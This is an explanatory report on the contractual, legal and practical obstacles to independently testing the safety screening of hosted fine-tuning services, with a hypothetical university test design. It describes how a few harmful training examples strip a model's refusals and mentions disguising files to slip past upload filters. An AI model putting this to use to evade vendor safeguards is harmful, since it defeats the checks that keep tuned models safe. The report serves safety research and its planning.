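# Terms-of-service and legal barriers to independent testing of fine-tuning services

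## What an outside test of a fine-tuning service is, and what can stop it

A fine-tuning service is a hosted product that trains an existing AI model further on examples a customer uploads. Businesses use these services to improve a general language model at one job, such as classifying documents or answering in a fixed format. The vendor is the company whose terms govern the service, whether it built the model or only hosts it. For instance, OpenAI sells training on its own models, and Microsoft sells training on OpenAI's models and others. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo some of that training, so vendors screen the uploaded data and the resulting model.

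In an independent test, people whom the vendor neither employs nor directs try to find out whether its screening works. They upload test data, see which examples the service accepts, and then question the resulting model. Useful test data includes material the vendor's rules usually forbid. A researcher who uploads it in good faith, meaning to find flaws and avoid harm, may still lose the account, face a contract claim or be accused of hacking. A more basic barrier since May 2026 is that some services no longer take new customers.

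### How the service works

The customer starts with a file of examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the model should learn to give. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, requires at least 10 examples and recommends starting with 50.

The provider then screens the file. In the process Microsoft described in March 2025, software scans the data during import. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the training job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories of harm, such as violence or self-harm. Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails for this reason.

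If the file passes, the vendor runs the training job on its own machines. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, give the mathematics. Let θ stand for the numerical weights of the original model, and let each of the *m* examples consist of a standing instruction *s*, a user's message *u* and a wanted answer *a*. Training looks for the change Δθ that minimises

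$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the uploaded answers as probable as possible. The training objective has no term that separates harmful answers from harmless ones, so any protection has to come from the original model's resistance to change, which is weak, or from the checks around the training job.

The vendor then examines the tuned model before the customer can use it. OpenAI assesses it in 13 categories, including hate, illicit advice, instructions for self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Each category has a pass threshold, and if too many of the evaluated examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories fell short. A model that passes gets its own address, and the customer can send it prompts like any other hosted model but never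 receives the weights. The vendor may also filter prompts and answers during use. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists this filter as a current defence, along with the data filter and the model check.

### The finding that made outside tests matter

In 2023 most work on making language models safe assumed that users could only type prompts. Qi and colleagues asked what happens when users can also train the model. They used small sets of harmful examples to train Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights anyone could download, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they reached through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The only setting they controlled in that service was the number of passes through the data. To test the models, they wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for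 harm.

Fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo responsive to nearly any harmful instruction. The researchers told OpenAI before publishing. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same team, adds that the tuned model complied with kinds of request that its training examples had not covered. They took this to mean that the training removed a general tendency to refuse and did not teach new harmful skills.

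Two other results affect how to design a test. Data with no openly harmful content could also weaken the safeguards, so a filter that detects only harmful text is not enough. Ordinary public datasets that researchers use to make models more helpful also weakened the safeguards, though less, so a customer with no bad intentions could make a model less safe without noticing.

Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* also sets a minimum of 10 examples, but tells customers that 10 are too few to influence a model's responses noticeably. That may be sound advice about teaching a model a business task, but ten examples were plenty to affect refusals, at least in the 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In October 2025, *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* still treated harmful fine-tuning as a vulnerability, partly because both the data and the tuned model can look innocent on inspection.

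None of this shows how often any vendor's screening fails today, because models and checks have changed since 2023. Finding the current rate would require a new test.

### Why the test needs forbidden data

Someone testing an ordinary chatbot types a dangerous question and sees whether the model refuses. The question may technically break a rule, but it is only text and leaves the model unchanged. A fine-tuning service also has a filter on uploaded files, and measuring how often it lets harmful files through requires sending it harmful files. Harmless files show only how often the filter rejects good data. The check on the tuned model is even harder to test, because it has something to catch only after a harmful file has passed the filter and the vendor has trained the model on it.

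Customers' reports suggest that publicly available moderation tools are a poor stand-in for the filter a vendor applies to fine-tuning data. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer ran a dataset through the company's public moderation tool, which flagged almost nothing. The fine-tuning service then refused the same data as unsafe. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer had set the public tool to a very strict threshold and got no flags, yet jobs using the file failed on GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini and succeeded on GPT-3.5. These complaints come from people who wanted their files accepted, and nobody outside OpenAI can verify them. But both indicate that a researcher can observe the real screening only by uploading a file, and the second suggests that the screening differs from model to model.

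The service also changes over time. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer retrained a model on an old dataset with the same settings, and it failed a safety check that it had passed before. A reply attributed this to a fault that OpenAI had since fixed. A test result therefore needs a date, and repeating the test means uploading the data again.

Permission to change one safeguard may not extend to another. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Ayala (2025) described an organisation that Microsoft had approved to change the content filters on its deployed models. Its training job still failed because the data contained violence, which the organisation needed for a classifier. A similar approval for a research team may not cover the training data it uploads.

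In a hypothetical example of a proper test, a university team plans to upload 60 files to one fine-tuning service. Forty files contain harmful data at graded levels of severity, and 20 are harmless controls. With a minimum of 10 examples per file, the team must prepare at least 600 examples, 400 of them for the harmful files. For each file, it will record whether the service refused the data, trained a model but blocked it, or released the model. It will also record how each released model answered a fixed set of questions. The team will use the controls to measure how often the service wrongly refuses harmless data and how much harmless training alone weakens the model. It needs the second measurement before it can attribute any weakening to the harmful data.

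How much the team can claim depends on the number of uploads. If the service stops all 40 harmful files, the team can say with 95% confidence that the screening misses fewer than about 7% of files like these. If the vendor closes the account after ten harmful uploads, all of them stopped, that upper limit rises to about 26%. Both figures assume that the files are independent draws, which is optimistic for a graded series written by one team.

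### Four obstacles

The team faces a contractual obstacle before it uploads anything. The terms of service, the agreement between vendor and customer, bind the customer to a usage policy, which lists the uses the vendor forbids. Qi and colleagues built their 330 test questions from such lists because a vendor's safeguards ought to enforce the vendor's own rules. But the more closely the test data match the policy, the more clearly they fall under its prohibitions. Whether a particular clause forbids a particular upload depends on the clause's wording.

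Account suspension is a temporary or permanent loss of access that the vendor can impose without going to court, even in the middle of a test. A single refused file is routine, and in its sample message Microsoft just asks the customer to "fix the data and try again". But if a tester submits forty files of rising severity and all are refused, the vendor may find it hard to tell the tester from an attacker looking for the filter's limits.

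Researchers also face legal risks beyond breach of contract. In the United States, the main concern is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the principal federal anti-hacking statute. A vendor or prosecutor might argue that a researcher violated it by going beyond permitted access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, could also apply.

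The last obstacle is withdrawal of the service. It differs in kind from the others because neither of the two promises researchers have proposed for vendors would help once a vendor has stopped accepting training jobs. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to bring legal claims over good-faith research that follows stated rules. A technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend accounts for such research, or to restore them after review.

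### Which services remain open

OpenAI's service, the one in the 2023 study, is closing in stages. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its public list of products due for retirement, gives the dates:

- On May 7, 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run fine-tuning before.
- On July 2, 2026, it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days.
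- From January 6, 2027, no customer can create a new job.

The May restriction took effect the day OpenAI notified developers, but the company promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less. A university project that still needs funding and ethics approval cannot act within a day. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its schedule. A customer quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, who had received the company's email, guessed that the reason was cost-cutting.

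Existing tuned models keep answering prompts until OpenAI retires their base model, so a team that already has one can keep prompting it after January, but cannot test the screening with new files. OpenAI has set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. Without GPT-3.5 Turbo, nobody can repeat the 2023 experiment on OpenAI's platform with the model it used. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, o4-mini was also the only model customers could tune with that method. A grader scores the model's answers, and training favours those that score higher.

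Microsoft is keeping the older OpenAI models trainable for longer. In a February 2026 post on its Foundry blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), Microsoft told customers that from April it would be the only provider of training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and that it would continue until at least the end of September. By June it had moved that date to April 2027. The extension covers existing customers only. For everyone else, training ends when the base model retires, which the June schedule put at October 1 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, October 14 for the GPT-4.1 family and October 16 for o4-mini.

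New customers have fewer models to choose from. In May 2026 Microsoft offered training on four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in public preview. It also announced that month that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 was generally available, with gated access. The Decoder reported from Microsoft's Build 2026 conference that developers could now also fine-tune the company's own MAI models. Based on the schedules and announcements that the two vendors published between May and August 2026, the position in December 2026 is as follows.

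| Vendor | Models | Who can start a training job | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Customers still active under the July 2 rule | January 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Existing customers | April 1, 2027 or later |
| Microsoft | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | Existing customers | April 14, 2027 or later |
| Microsoft | o4-mini | Existing customers | April 16, 2027 or later |
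| Microsoft | GPT-5, by reinforcement only | Customers with gated access | No training end date given; base model retires February 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft | Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b | Customers using the public preview | No date given |
| Microsoft | MAI models | Developers using Microsoft's Foundry platform | No date given |

In January 2024, Stanford HAI listed OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon among the companies that offered customer fine-tuning or had announced plans to. That list is out of date. During 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft both changed which models they will train and for whom. A team looking for another service to test would need to check the current documentation of Google, Amazon, Mistral, Together AI and Thinking Machines to see what each now offers and to which customers.

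The hypothetical university team can upload its 60 files to OpenAI if it was already using a tuned GPT-4.1 model through the summer and finishes creating jobs before January 6. A team starting from nothing cannot, but it could still try the open-weight previews at Microsoft. An attacker can download those models and train them with no screening, so a gap in Microsoft's checks matters less there than it would for a model whose weights are secret.

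## Checking the test against the vendor's terms

A team that still qualifies for OpenAI's fine-tuning service should read the contract before it prepares any test data. The contract, OpenAI's Services Agreement for businesses and developers, binds the whole university. Anyone who clicks "I agree" for an organisation declares that they have authority to bind it, which a doctoral student who opens an account in the university's name may not have. The university is also responsible for all activity under its account, and OpenAI warns developers that an entire organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

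*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) explains that breaking a company's usage policy also breaks its terms of service, and that the company can respond by closing the account or taking legal action.

### Which document prevails

Four OpenAI documents matter most to a tester: the customer's order, the Services Agreement, the *Service terms* (2026), which add rules for particular products, and the *Usage policies* (2026). The Services Agreement ranks them in this order, highest first.

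| Rank | Document | Edition | What a tester should look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order form (a signed order, or the web page where the customer buys) | Date of the order | Any written permission to test |
| 2 | Service terms | Updated November 13, 2026 | Rules on the API and on training files |
| 3 | Services Agreement | Effective January 1, 2026 | Restrictions, suspension, liability, disputes |
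| 4 | Usage policies | Effective November 20, 2026 | Forbidden uses and exceptions |

The quotations below are from the previous edition of the Services Agreement, which took effect on May 31, 2025, according to the forum notice *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025). ConductAtlas (2026), a website that archives companies' terms, dates the current edition to January 1, 2026. The passages it quotes match the 2025 text but do not include the list of restrictions in clause 3.3, so a tester should compare the 2025 version of that clause with the one in the edition that governs the account.

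A higher-ranking document prevails only where it conflicts with a lower one. The Services Agreement has no clause permitting safety tests, so a ban on them in the usage policies applies in full, even though the policies rank last. If OpenAI agreed to the test in the order form, that permission would override the ban. Written permission in a signed order would therefore protect a research team better than any argument about the policy's wording.

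OpenAI ranks its service terms second, but also counts them among the "OpenAI Policies", which it ranks last. The service terms resolve this inconsistency, since they control in any conflict with the main agreement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the same rule, so its *Service Specific Terms* control for the services they cover.

OpenAI's service terms contain no set of fine-tuning rules. OpenAI mentions training files there only when it lists the cases in which it will not cover a customer against intellectual property claims, such as when the customer had no right to use the files. But it also requires customers to use the API "in accordance with the applicable documentation", so the developer guide has contractual force. In that guide, OpenAI tells a customer whose tuned model fails a safety check to find out which categories failed and improve the training data. This suggests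 that one failed check is an ordinary event and not a breach, but it does not amount to permission to cause failures on purpose.

Testers may also be unsure which version of the policy applies. OpenAI applies the policies in force when the agreement took effect, at the customer's most recent order, or at the most recent renewal, whichever is latest. Another clause makes updates binding on customers who keep using the service, but exempts order forms that both sides signed before OpenAI gave notice of the update. A university that negotiated an order in spring 2026 may still be under the October 2025 policy, while a team that pays by card on the website should assume that the newest one applies. OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) confirms that express permissions in existing agreements continue.

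### Models tuned through a cloud platform

On a cloud platform, a team must follow the host's account terms and may also have to follow the model developer's own list of forbidden uses. Databricks, a data and AI platform, keeps a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) in its documentation, which suggests that customers who use OpenAI's models through Databricks must follow OpenAI's rules too. The copy is the October 2025 edition, so it may differ from the policy that OpenAI's direct customers follow.

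Buying through a reseller is simpler. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to public bodies, distributes a copy of OpenAI's agreement with the same opening restrictions. The customer accepts OpenAI's terms, and the order it signs with the reseller takes first place in the ranking. A cloud host such as Microsoft instead contracts with customers on its own terms. For a model tuned there, the team should read, in order:

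1. the host's customer agreement and the order, for the rules on suspension, liability and governing law;
2. the host's terms for its AI services, including any for fine-tuning or for preview products;
3. the host's list of forbidden uses;
4. the model developer's licence or usage policy, and the clause through which the host makes it binding.

One of these documents should contain a clause on conflicts. If none does, the team should follow the strictest rule, because that satisfies both companies.

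Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the hosts of open-weight models each write their own terms, so OpenAI's contract doesn't establish what theirs allow. A developer's rules also still apply when anyone can download its model. Meta, for example, has a policy for its Llama models, from which the 2023 study took some of its categories of harm. A team tuning Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct at Microsoft should therefore look for two lists of forbidden uses, one from Meta and one from Microsoft.

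Technical guides cannot replace these documents. A tester can learn from Microsoft's description of its data screening what will probably happen to a file, but not whether the contract allows them to upload it.

### Who can permit a safety test

The most direct obstacle in OpenAI's current policy, effective November 20, 2026, is a ban on "unsolicited safety testing", which the policy does not define. The ban is probably older than this edition, because OpenAI does not list it among the November changes.

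The phrase most naturally means that nobody may test the safety of OpenAI's services without an invitation from OpenAI. It could also refer to using OpenAI's models to test someone else's system, since the same list covers breaking into other people's systems. If it referred only to that, this ban would not cover the university team, but the team would still face the next item on the list, "circumventing our safeguards". Relying on the narrower reading would be a considerable risk.

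A more promising phrase comes later in the policy, where OpenAI allows customers to use its models for "research, software development, model evaluation and benchmarking". But the phrase belongs to the rules against training rival models and applies "within these boundaries", so it is probably meant to reassure customers that those rules do not stop ordinary research. That makes it a weak basis for overriding a ban elsewhere in the policy. Measuring how well a tuned model sorts invoices is clearly evaluation, and measuring how often the screening misses instructions for making weapons is clearly safety testing, but the policy does not make clear which category covers a test of whether training on harmless data makes a model less likely to refuse.

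OpenAI can make exceptions, so it decides who may test its own screening. It considers exceptions case by case, looking at the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. It may require written terms, and an exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. The one example OpenAI gives concerns national security, intelligence and law enforcement. The policy contains no criteria for academic researchers and no deadline for an answer. Customers can appeal if they think OpenAI has enforced the policy wrongly, but the policy provides no appeal if OpenAI refuses an exception.

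Anthropic's exemption for security research does not automatically cover tests of Anthropic's hosted service. The cyber section of its usage policy does not prohibit testing on systems the researcher owns, with "the authorization of the system owner", or within an authorised bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure policy. Anthropic owns the hosted service, so the researcher still needs its permission or a programme whose scope includes the test. The exemption also applies only to the cyber section, so it does not cover test data that break the rules on weapons. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), dated March 16, describes contracts that adjust the restrictions for government customers, but a university would have to ask Anthropic for the same treatment.

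### Forbidden content

OpenAI mostly forbids uses rather than topics. Customers may not use the services "for" threats, weapons development, illicit activities and so on. A researcher who uploads a threatening message to see whether a filter catches it might argue that they are not using the service for threats.

That argument has two weaknesses. First, the refusal message quoted in *Fine-tuning blocked* refers to "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", so OpenAI treats the examples themselves as violations, whatever the customer meant to do with them. The words "too many" imply that a file with a few such examples can pass, but passing the filter doesn't mean the contract permits them. Second, a team that says it uploaded the file only as a test admits to breaking the ban on safety testing.

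Some content rules apply whatever the purpose of the test. OpenAI bans child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material, and reports apparent cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. A team should leave this category out of its test data, even though OpenAI checks tuned models for it.

OpenAI's Services Agreement contains two less obvious rules. It bars customers from submitting information that needs a government licence for release or export, which could include detailed technical data about weapons. Customers also promise that they have all the rights and permissions needed for their input, so a team that copies harmful examples from a published dataset should check the dataset's licence and remove personal data that it has no basis to use.

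### Bypassing safeguards and reverse engineering

In clause 3.3(h) of its Services Agreement, OpenAI forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations for the Services". This rule is fairly new for business customers, because the restrictions in the earlier *Business Terms*, which the Services Agreement replaced, did not include it. OpenAI uses almost the same words in its consumer terms of January 2026, so it is unlikely to have dropped the rule for businesses.

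If the team uploads a plainly harmful, undisguised file through the ordinary route and the filter accepts it, it is hard to say that the team bypassed anything, because the filter checked the file and failed to catch it. Uploading a file altered to look harmless to the filter is a much clearer breach.

OpenAI could still argue that the bypass happened during training and not at the filter, because a model's tendency to refuse is itself a safety mitigation and harmful training can remove it. But the 2023 study found that ordinary, harmless data can also weaken refusals, so taken literally, this argument would put paying customers in breach for using the service as advertised. A sensible reading therefore requires some intention to defeat the safeguard. A careful lawyer could argue either way about whether the team has that intention, since it intends to measure the safeguard, which includes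 finding out whether it can be defeated.

Reverse engineering is less of a worry. OpenAI defines it as taking software apart, attempting to extract or steal a model, or trying to discover the "source code or underlying components" of its services, except where the law protects such work. A count of how many of 40 files the screening blocks reveals none of these. Working out the filter's threshold for each category and publishing a copy that behaves the same way would come much closer to reverse engineering. Anthropic's clause, as ConductAtlas quotes it from the company's commercial terms, forbids customers to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services" or to support anyone else's attempt. A researcher who gives detailed results to another group could violate the ban on supporting others.

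### Building other models

A fine-tuning test produces a new model, but training that model on the vendor's own service does not by itself make it a competitor. Under the Services Agreement, OpenAI lets customers use a model's output to tune models within OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It also lets them build classifiers if they do not distribute the classifiers or offer them commercially to others.

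Problems arise when data move between services. In November 2026, OpenAI spelled out its ban on using its models to help train "alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. The ban covers writing training data, scoring answers and selecting examples, even when someone else trains the model. It also covers evaluation outputs that someone later uses or supplies for such training.

This affects the university team at two points. The first is when it creates the training data. If the team asks an OpenAI model to write the 600 examples and then uploads them to fine-tune an open-weight model at Microsoft, it has used OpenAI's output to train another company's model. The team could reply that it built the model to be measured and will never offer it as a substitute. That argument is reasonable but may not hold, and writing the examples by hand avoids the question. The second is after the test, if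 another laboratory asks for the scored answers to train a safer chatbot. Using an OpenAI model to score the answers, as the 2023 study did with GPT-4, is evaluation, but supplying the scores to train a rival product is a forbidden use.

ConductAtlas quotes an Anthropic clause that requires customers to get the company's approval before using its services to create a rival product or train "competing AI models". Whether the clause applies depends on why the customer used the service, while OpenAI's newer rule covers the outputs wherever they end up.

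### Publishing the results

Some software licences forbid customers from publishing performance tests. The restrictions in OpenAI's 2025 agreement include no such clause, and the company's current policy allows benchmarking, but other clauses are still worth checking.

The "No Publicity" clause requires each side to get the other's written permission before using the other's name or logo on its "websites, media, or marketing materials", or making a public statement about their relationship or the agreement. The clause is obviously aimed at advertising, but a university website that announces "we tested OpenAI's screening" also uses the company's name, and a paper's methods section that describes the account and its terms might count as a statement about the agreement. The contract also includes a separate Sharing and Publication Policy, which the team should read before submitting a paper.

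Confidentiality is a smaller problem for an ordinary account. The confidentiality clause covers information that one side discloses and the other should reasonably understand to be confidential, so it probably doesn't cover refusal messages that any customer might receive. But if OpenAI grants an exception and explains how its screening works, the clause could cover that explanation, so the team should agree with OpenAI in advance on what it may publish. A feedback clause also lets OpenAI use whatever the team reports about the service without paying for it.

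Doubts like these can change research even when no vendor takes action. Longpre and colleagues concluded that researchers sometimes delayed disclosure or shared results only with close contacts because they did not know what they could safely publish. Their evidence was informal discussions among people who test AI systems.

### The 60 files under OpenAI's terms

The table applies OpenAI's terms to the university team's 40 harmful files and 20 controls, and to what the team does afterwards, on the assumption that the team has no permission from OpenAI.

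| Upload or step | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless files, uploaded only to compare training methods | Allowed | The policy permits research and benchmarking |
| The same 20 files, uploaded as controls | Unclear, probably forbidden | The content is permitted, but the files serve an unsolicited safety test |
| Mild files, such as violent passages from fiction | Unclear on content, forbidden as a test | The policy bans promoting violence, not every description of it |
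| Severe files, such as instructions for serious crimes | Forbidden | They break the content rules and serve an unsolicited safety test |
| Files disguised to get past the filter | Forbidden | Disguise is the clearest case of circumventing safeguards |
| Files that sexualise children | Forbidden | No research purpose excuses them |
| Questioning a tuned model that the service released | Unclear, probably forbidden | It continues the same test, though evaluation is allowed in general |
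| Giving scored answers to a developer of rival models for training | Forbidden | The ban covers outputs from evaluations |
| Publishing the share of files refused | Unclear | No express ban on benchmarks, but the publicity clause may apply |

A written exception from OpenAI could move most of the testing rows to "allowed" if it named the categories of data, the number of uploads and the questions for the tuned models. The team should also ask for the exception to cover the controls, because the team cannot interpret the results without them. An exception that mentioned only "red teaming" (probing a system for flaws as an attacker would) might leave it unclear whether the training files and publication were allowed.

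### What a breach means in contract law

If a customer breaches the terms, the vendor's easiest remedy is to cut off the service. OpenAI may limit or suspend access if the customer violates the agreement or its policies, if the law requires it, or if it is necessary to address a "Security Emergency", which means any use that could reasonably cause a security risk or a credible risk of harm or liability. OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice first, but may act without notice where necessary.

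Ending the contract takes longer. Either side can terminate for a material (serious) breach that the other fails to fix within 30 days of written notice. OpenAI therefore cannot terminate at will, but its power to suspend is broad enough that the effect on a research team may be the same. After termination, OpenAI deletes the customer's content within 30 days, with some exceptions, and any unpaid minimum commitment falls due unless the customer terminated for cause. OpenAI may keep content that broke the restrictions and may share information about it where the law requires or to protect others from harm.

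Anthropic appears to have similar powers. An archived edition of its *Usage Policy* lets it "throttle, suspend, or terminate" access after a violation. According to a machine-generated summary by ConductAtlas, Anthropic's June 2025 commercial terms also let it suspend API access without liability once it identifies a security or compliance issue.

A vendor claiming damages for a forbidden upload must normally prove that the breach caused a loss and show how large the loss was, because contract law compensates for loss. California law, which governs OpenAI's contracts with most customers outside Europe, allows only a nominal sum where a breach has caused no appreciable harm, and it does not allow punitive damages for a breach of contract alone. Irish law governs contracts with customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

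It is not obvious what loss 60 uploads would cause. The customer pays for the training, so the vendor would probably point to staff time spent investigating the account. It might also claim for business lost after the paper appeared. The team would answer that customers left because of the flaw, which the uploads only revealed.

Under OpenAI's agreement, neither side can normally claim indirect losses such as lost profits, but a customer who breaks the restrictions in clause 3.3 loses that protection. A separate cap still limits each side's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. That cap does not apply to "gross negligence or willful misconduct", which the agreement does not define.

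Suppose the team paid OpenAI $600 over the year, and OpenAI proves that its investigation cost $20,000. Under the cap, the team's university owes at most $600, but it could owe the full $20,000 if the arbitrator finds wilful misconduct. OpenAI would argue that the team had read the ban and uploaded the files anyway. The team would reply that a deliberate act is not misconduct when its purpose is to find a flaw and report it. A record of the team's precautions would support this argument, but the outcome is uncertain.

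An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, and this one has no cap. If a third party brings legal proceedings against OpenAI over the customer's content, or over a use that broke the agreement, the customer must pay OpenAI's resulting liabilities and costs. Such proceedings are unlikely if the test stays in the laboratory. They become more likely if the team publishes dangerous answers from the tuned model or uses training examples that contain private information about real people.

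Most disputes would never reach a courtroom, because OpenAI requires the two sides to try to settle informally for 60 days and then use binding arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides. OpenAI can still ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop, against "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services", and it would not have to prove the amount of its loss to get one. The court could punish a team that ignored the order. A legal safe harbor would rule out such claims in advance.

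A breach of contract is not in itself a crime. The other party can enforce the contract, but a prosecutor needs a statute that makes the conduct an offence and must prove every element of that offence, whatever the contract forbids. A single upload can still break both a contract and a criminal law. Whether it amounts to hacking depends on the wording of the anti-hacking statutes and on how courts have read them.

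## How vendors suspend accounts, and what a suspension costs

OpenAI has published part of its procedure for suspending customers, though not the part that would matter most to someone testing a fine-tuning service.

### OpenAI's warning and cut-off procedure

In its developer documentation, as it stood in November 2026, OpenAI describes what happens to organisations that send risky requests to GPT-5:

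1. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, assigns each request a level of risk.
2. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email.
3. If the requests continue past a set time, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to GPT-5, and every later request to that model fails.

OpenAI does not say how many high-risk requests trigger the email, and it reserves the right to change its criteria. A team that reads the warning promptly can stop sending such requests and keep its access. If the email goes to a university administrator who is on holiday, the week may pass before the testers hear of it. Testers can reduce this risk by checking beforehand who receives these notices.

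These steps apply to GPT-5, while OpenAI's fine-tuning service trains GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI refers developers to its fine-tuning guide for the safeguards on customised models, and the guide contains no such timetable. A researcher therefore can't count on a week's grace period after OpenAI rejects a file.

OpenAI's general rules on warnings are broader. *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists attempts to get around safety filters and "excessive or abnormal usage patterns" among the reasons for a warning. Submitting forty harmful files in a row could look like both. OpenAI says that a warning is a notice, not a suspension, but that continued violations may lead to permanent deactivation. In its separate explanation of deactivations, OpenAI says it gives warnings for "certain policy violations", so it could deactivate an account without one.

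### How one tester can cost an organisation its access

Many of OpenAI's customers build products that thousands of people use. OpenAI recommends that these customers attach a safety identifier to each request, so it can tell end users apart without learning who they are. The identifier is a stable code for one person, such as a hashed (irreversibly scrambled) email address. If a request looks suspicious, OpenAI may hold back the answer while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident that the user broke its policies, it blocks the identifier, and it currently has no way to unblock one. For now, OpenAI uses these restrictions only for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry.

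Identifiers would protect the university team during only part of its test. They work with the two interfaces through which customers send prompts to a tuned model, so the team could label its questions. OpenAI does not list file uploads or training jobs among the requests that accept an identifier, so the 60 files would count as the organisation's own. Even where identifiers work, the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. OpenAI also asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so a tester who switched to a new identifier after a block would make the team's position worse.

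If several laboratories share one account, a linguist who has never sent a harmful prompt could lose access because of a colleague's safety test.

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* says that the company also bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the customer's entire API account. Anthropic sometimes puts a whole organisation on hold, and members whose own accounts are in good standing can then request a review. Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, a Vietnamese news article from October 2026, reports that repeated violations can lead Google to restrict a person's use of Gemini and, in some cases, their whole Google account. This report is secondhand, and a team should check it against Google's own terms, but it is a good reason not to run a test from the account that holds the team's email.

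### What follows a failed training job

In its fine-tuning guide, OpenAI treats a failed safety check as a reason to improve the data and mentions no warning or suspension as a consequence.

Microsoft's similar guidance, *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, describes a second check after training, in which software simulates a conversation with the tuned model and measures how often the model produces harmful content. If the model fails, Microsoft refuses to deploy it and asks the customer to review the data and resubmit. The service logs only whether the model is deployable. Microsoft mentions no penalty for the account but doesn't rule one out, and nothing in this description would stop it from counting a customer's failures. Anthropic's guidance on warnings and bans does not cover training jobs. A team planning to use Google's service should ask Google in writing what a rejected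 file means for the account.

Customers' complaints suggest that vendors don't suspend an account over every rejected job. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, thomas11 wrote that OpenAI had wrongly flagged their training jobs several times, most recently rejecting a $500 job for harassment. The data taught the model a specialised programming language. The customer was still submitting jobs a week later and did not mention a warning. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, another customer reported that the service was refusing nearly every job, even those using data it had accepted before, but did not mention a suspension. Nobody has verified these reports, and both customers believed their data were harmless. OpenAI might respond quite differently to someone who sends harmful files on purpose.

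Some fine-tuning jobs fail for technical reasons rather than safety violations. In a log from *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a job's files passed validation in seven seconds and training finished about 47 minutes later, but the job then failed because the safety evaluation hit an internal error three times. A team whose job fails should read the error message before concluding that the vendor has counted a violation against it.

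### Known suspensions

Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research, and that Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had done so most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't tell what triggered the suspensions or how long they lasted. They also described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

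Longpre and colleagues describe one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of their paper. He found that simple prompts could make Midjourney produce images nearly identical to copyrighted ones. He told VentureBeat that Midjourney banned him three times, which cost him nearly $300, and that the first ban came within eight hours of his investigation and his posting of the results. Shortly afterwards, he said, the company changed its terms to blame users for infringing images. In the terms Longpre and colleagues quote, Midjourney told users who knowingly infringe and cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

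Midjourney gave no reason for the suspensions, but the timing suggests that it was reacting to Southen's findings. Because he investigated and published at nearly the same time, nobody outside the company can tell whether the prompts or the publicity led to the first ban. A research team should allow for either possibility and finish collecting data before it announces anything.

A limited search found no public case from 2025 or 2026 of a vendor suspending a researcher over fine-tuning uploads. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, since researchers often keep such disputes private, as the anonymous cases of 2024 show.

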